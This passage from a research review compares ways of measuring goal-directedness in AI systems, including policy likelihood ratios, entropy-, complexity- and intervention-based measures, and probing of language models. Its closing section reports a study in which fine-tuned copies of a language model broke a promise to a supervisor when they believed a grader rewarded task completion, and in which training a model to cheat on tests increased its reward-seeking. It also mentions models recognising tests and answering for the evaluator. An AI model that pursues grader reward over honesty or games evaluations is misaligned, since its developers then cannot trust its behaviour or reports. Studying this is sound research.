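This defence doesn't fully support $G$, however. Describing a system in terms of goals is useful if the description predicts better than the available alternatives, including a description of the mechanism. With UPS as the baseline, $G$ only requires the goal description to predict better than coin tosses. A simple physical rule predicts the pendulum perfectly, so attributing a goal to the pendulum adds nothing, even though the pendulum's ratio is above 1. The policy already lists what the system does in every state of the MDP, so a goal could help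 only with predictions about other environments.

Even a known goal may not be enough for such predictions. Bellot and colleagues give the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. It knows that treatment A works for 60% of its patients and treatment B for 40%, and that blood pressure also affects the outcome. Some patients then start taking a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at one level. Two models of the disease fit all the earlier data perfectly:

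| Model | Treatment A with the second drug | Treatment B with the second drug |
|---|---|---|
| First | works for 80% | works for 20% |
| Second | works for 40% | works for 80% |

An observer who knows that the AI wants to help as many patients as possible still can't predict its choice, because nothing in its behaviour shows which model it has learned. Bellot and colleagues prove exactly when an observer can rule out at least one choice. Ruling one out tends to be easier if the new condition was already common in the earlier data.

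### Can anyone measure goal-directedness objectively?

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Nina Rajcic and Anders Søgaard argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness. They divide existing measures into behavioural and mechanistic, where mechanistic measures examine a system's internals. They count Xu and Rivera's method as mechanistic because its classifier takes a language model's activations as input. That description fits the language-model experiment, but the definition of $G$ refers only to policies.

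Two of their objections therefore apply to the activation classifiers but not to $G$. One is that different systems, or even different parts of one system, can implement the same goal in very different ways. The other is that a goal may lie partly outside the system. For example, a mouse may be searching for cheese while representing only something yellow.

Rajcic and Søgaard also trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two tasks, and tested whether a classifier could identify the task from the raw weights. It did no better than chance, which they take as evidence that networks don't encode goals directly. This conclusion is too strong, since the classifiers in *MLDS* identified the source of a network's training data from its weights. Many different sets of weights can also make a multi-layer linear network compute the same function, so multiplying the layers together before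 classifying might have revealed the task.

Their objection about granularity is more relevant to $G$. A mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and a tennis player might want to win, or to win within an hour. Computing $G$ doesn't require naming a goal, but choosing the reward functions raises the same question of how specific the goals should be. Moving rewards from transitions to rooms changed the ratio for Switch from 14/12 to 0.

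Another example has two mice competing for the same cheese. Each mouse's best move depends on what the other will do, and the computation needed to solve such problems grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. A goal process that included other agents would have to solve these problems for every sampled reward function.

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, reach a similar conclusion about agency, a system's capacity to steer outcomes toward a goal. They start from four conditions for agency and argue that each depends on a choice by the observer:

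- An agent has a boundary, but a person's stick can count as part of the person or part of the surroundings.
- An agent is the source of its actions, but identifying the source depends on which causal variables the observer includes.
- An agent has a goal, but even a broken thermostat stuck at 20 degrees could have the goal of setting the temperature to 20 degrees.
- An agent adapts, but a fixed policy counts as adaptive if any change in its actions is enough, and as non-adaptive if the rule itself has to change.

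They call the combination of these choices a reference frame. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a formal proof to later work.

We can easily calculate how $G$ depends on such choices. Suppose we add a second button in each room that keeps the system where it is. Rewards still depend only on how the system moves between rooms, so both buttons for staying earn the same. The systems move between the rooms exactly as before, but random policies now stay more often. The ratio for Always left and Always right rises from 1.42 to 1.59, and the ratio for Switch rises from 1.17 to 2.63, the highest of all.

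*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that frame-dependence would make agency a property of the observer's perspective rather than of the system. It proposes that genuine agency requires the highest of three classes of information processing. But this account still requires someone to draw a boundary between external information and internal states. Frame-dependence could also be true even if it has the unwelcome consequence the paper describes.

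A likelihood ratio depends on which two processes it compares, but it is objective in the sense that everyone who compares the same two gets the same number. An evaluator can say that the policy Always right is 1.42 times as probable under URS as under UPS, and anyone can check that. The claim "this policy is goal-directed" doesn't specify the processes, and it may be false for a different pair.

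Rajcic and Søgaard can accept a ratio of this kind. They want researchers to state their assumptions prominently and apply the existing measures only where appropriate, but they don't reject those measures as useless. Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame arbitrary, but suggest that predictive power could be a principle for choosing one. The remaining question is then which pair of processes, if any, gives ratios that predict how systems behave in new situations. This is an empirical question that Xu and Rivera's experiments don't answer.

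### Rival measures

MacDermott and colleagues also build on Dennett. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, is how much better one can predict a system's actions by assuming it pursues a given utility function than by guessing uniformly. To allow for different levels of skill, they use the most random policy that achieves each level of utility. When the utility function is unknown, they use the one that predicts best.

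In their example, a mouse finds cheese on its left or its right and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction gives the actual choice an average log probability of −0.50, and a uniform guess gives −0.69, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the logarithm of 2.

If utility depends only on the room, Always left and Always right score 0.69 per move in the two-room world, while Switch and Stay score 0. This matches the result for $G$ with rewards on rooms, where the ratios were 2 and 0. If utility can depend on the actions themselves, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues therefore warn against measuring a language model's goal-directedness with respect to the text it outputs. But the score can be misleadingly low if the evaluator leaves out the variable that a system's goal depends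 on.

The AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy proposed a measure based on complexity, which Xu and Rivera summarise as

$$g(\pi) = \sup_{u,M}\left(\min_{\pi'} K(\pi') - K(u,M)\right).$$

Here $K$ is the length of the shortest program that produces something, $u$ is a utility function and $M$ is a universal computer that determines the prior over environments. The minimum covers all policies that do at least as well as $\pi$ on $u$. A policy scores highly if some goal is simple to state but only complicated policies achieve it as well. Contrived goals don't raise the score, because a utility function that spells out the policy is about as long as the policy.

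A policy always does as well as itself, so its score can't exceed the length of its own shortest program. Two bits are enough to specify any policy in the two-room world, so no policy there can score much above zero. A chess program that searches every possible game would also get a modest score, because it is short, even though no computer could finish running it. Counting computing time as well as length would address this. But no algorithm can compute $K$ in general, so the definition is more useful as a theoretical standard than as a test.

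*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent roughly as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. An online summary of the paper gives the example of a rock that happens to be the perfect size to reduce the flow of water through a pipe. The rock would not change its size if the pipe were wider, but a mouse looking for cheese on an icy floor would change its route if the ice became more slippery or the cheese were more likely to be on the left.

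In this test, an experimenter changes how slippery the ice is, keeps everything else fixed and checks whether the mouse's policy changes. The experimenter then repeats this after making the cheese independent of the mouse's position. If the mouse no longer responds to the ice, it cared about its position only as a way of getting cheese.

The copied table fails this test when someone swaps the buttons. But if its owner copies the optimiser again after every change, the table and its owner together pass. The result therefore depends on where the observer draws the boundary, and Kenton and colleagues accept that it depends on the choice of variables. A commenter on the summary also objected that people often can't intervene on a real system's mechanisms, and know them only from the events they produce.

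*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* separates goals from skill with the formula

$$\text{GD} = \frac{\text{actual performance} - \text{random performance}}{\text{performance with full use of abilities} - \text{random performance}}.$$

To find the denominator in one task, the researchers asked each model only to estimate the heights of blocks and recorded its errors. They then simulated the height of the tower that a builder with those errors would make if it always chose the two blocks that seemed tallest. A model scores 0.5 if it builds a 16 cm tower when random choices would give 15 cm and full use of its ability would give 17 cm.

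Of the models tested in spring 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to a full score. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but moved on after measuring each one once. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped, but did not bring it close to full use of its abilities.

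The measure handles both the indifferent system and the unskilled one well. But it covers only the goal in the prompt, so a model that hurries because its training rewarded short answers may score low while pursuing brevity effectively.

### Looking inside the system

Arghal and colleagues addressed the problem of skill differently, by comparing a language model's moves with the map of the grid that they decoded from its activations. An action that is wrong on the real grid may be sensible if the model's map is mistaken.

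A small neural network decoded the contents of each cell with about 70% accuracy, and up to 75.7% on 11 by 11 grids. A linear classifier reached only 39.1% on the same grids. On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal on the decoded grid. Of the moves that were suboptimal on the real grid, 57.9% were optimal on the decoded one. Arghal and colleagues interpret these moves as failures of representation rather than of goal-directedness.

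That interpretation is plausible but not certain. On an open grid, two of the four moves are often optimal, so a random move would often suit the decoded map. The model's moves also fit the real grid slightly better than the decoded one, with an average of about 87%. When the researchers replaced activations in a single layer, the model's moves did not change. The decoded map may therefore contain information that the model doesn't use to choose its moves.

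The table compares the measures on the four hard cases.

| Measure | What it needs | Copied table | Capable but indifferent | Goal but little skill | Complex, no goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $G$ | two processes, many policies | same as the optimiser | depends on what it does instead | low, unless the goal process includes clumsy policies | unpredictable |
| MacDermott and colleagues | chosen variables, access to the environment | same as the optimiser | low for the task | low | low, unless utility depends on actions |
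| Kosoy | lengths of shortest programs | same as the optimiser | depends on what it does instead | low | near zero |
| Kenton and colleagues | interventions | not an agent | not an agent for this task | an agent, if it adapts | not an agent, unless it adapts |
| *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* | a named goal, separate ability tests | 1 or more | low | up to 1 | about 0 |
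| Arghal and colleagues | a named goal, activations | no map to decode | accurate map, poor moves | moves that suit a faulty map | no consistent match |

(The copied table can score above 1 on the ability-based measure if it contains moves for the main task but no answers for the ability tests.)

### Changing what a model believes

Two systems with different goals can behave identically as long as the same actions serve both goals. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studies a case that matters for safety, in which an automated grader scores a language model's outputs during training. A model whose goal is a high score from the grader and one whose goal is to do what its developers intend act alike whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

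To separate them, the researchers changed the model's beliefs by fine-tuning two copies of it, each on a different set of made-up documents. In one set, the grader rewards completing the task while the developer's leadership prefers honesty, and in the other these preferences are reversed. Both copies then faced a task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would be less reliable, because a capable model may recognise the test and give the answer it thinks the evaluator wants.

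The models came from different stages of a training run of OpenAI's o3 that did not include safety training.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise, grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late model's honesty depended largely on what it believed the grader would reward. Training another model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

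This is close to the causal test of Kenton and colleagues, except that the experimenters change the model's beliefs about the consequences of its actions, not the world itself. Unlike $G$, it provides evidence about which goal guides the behaviour, but it requires candidate goals and permission to fine-tune the model. As a side effect, both sets of documents made the early model break its promise much less often, probably because they drew attention to honesty. Højmark and colleagues therefore rely on the difference between the two copies' rates rather than on either rate alone.
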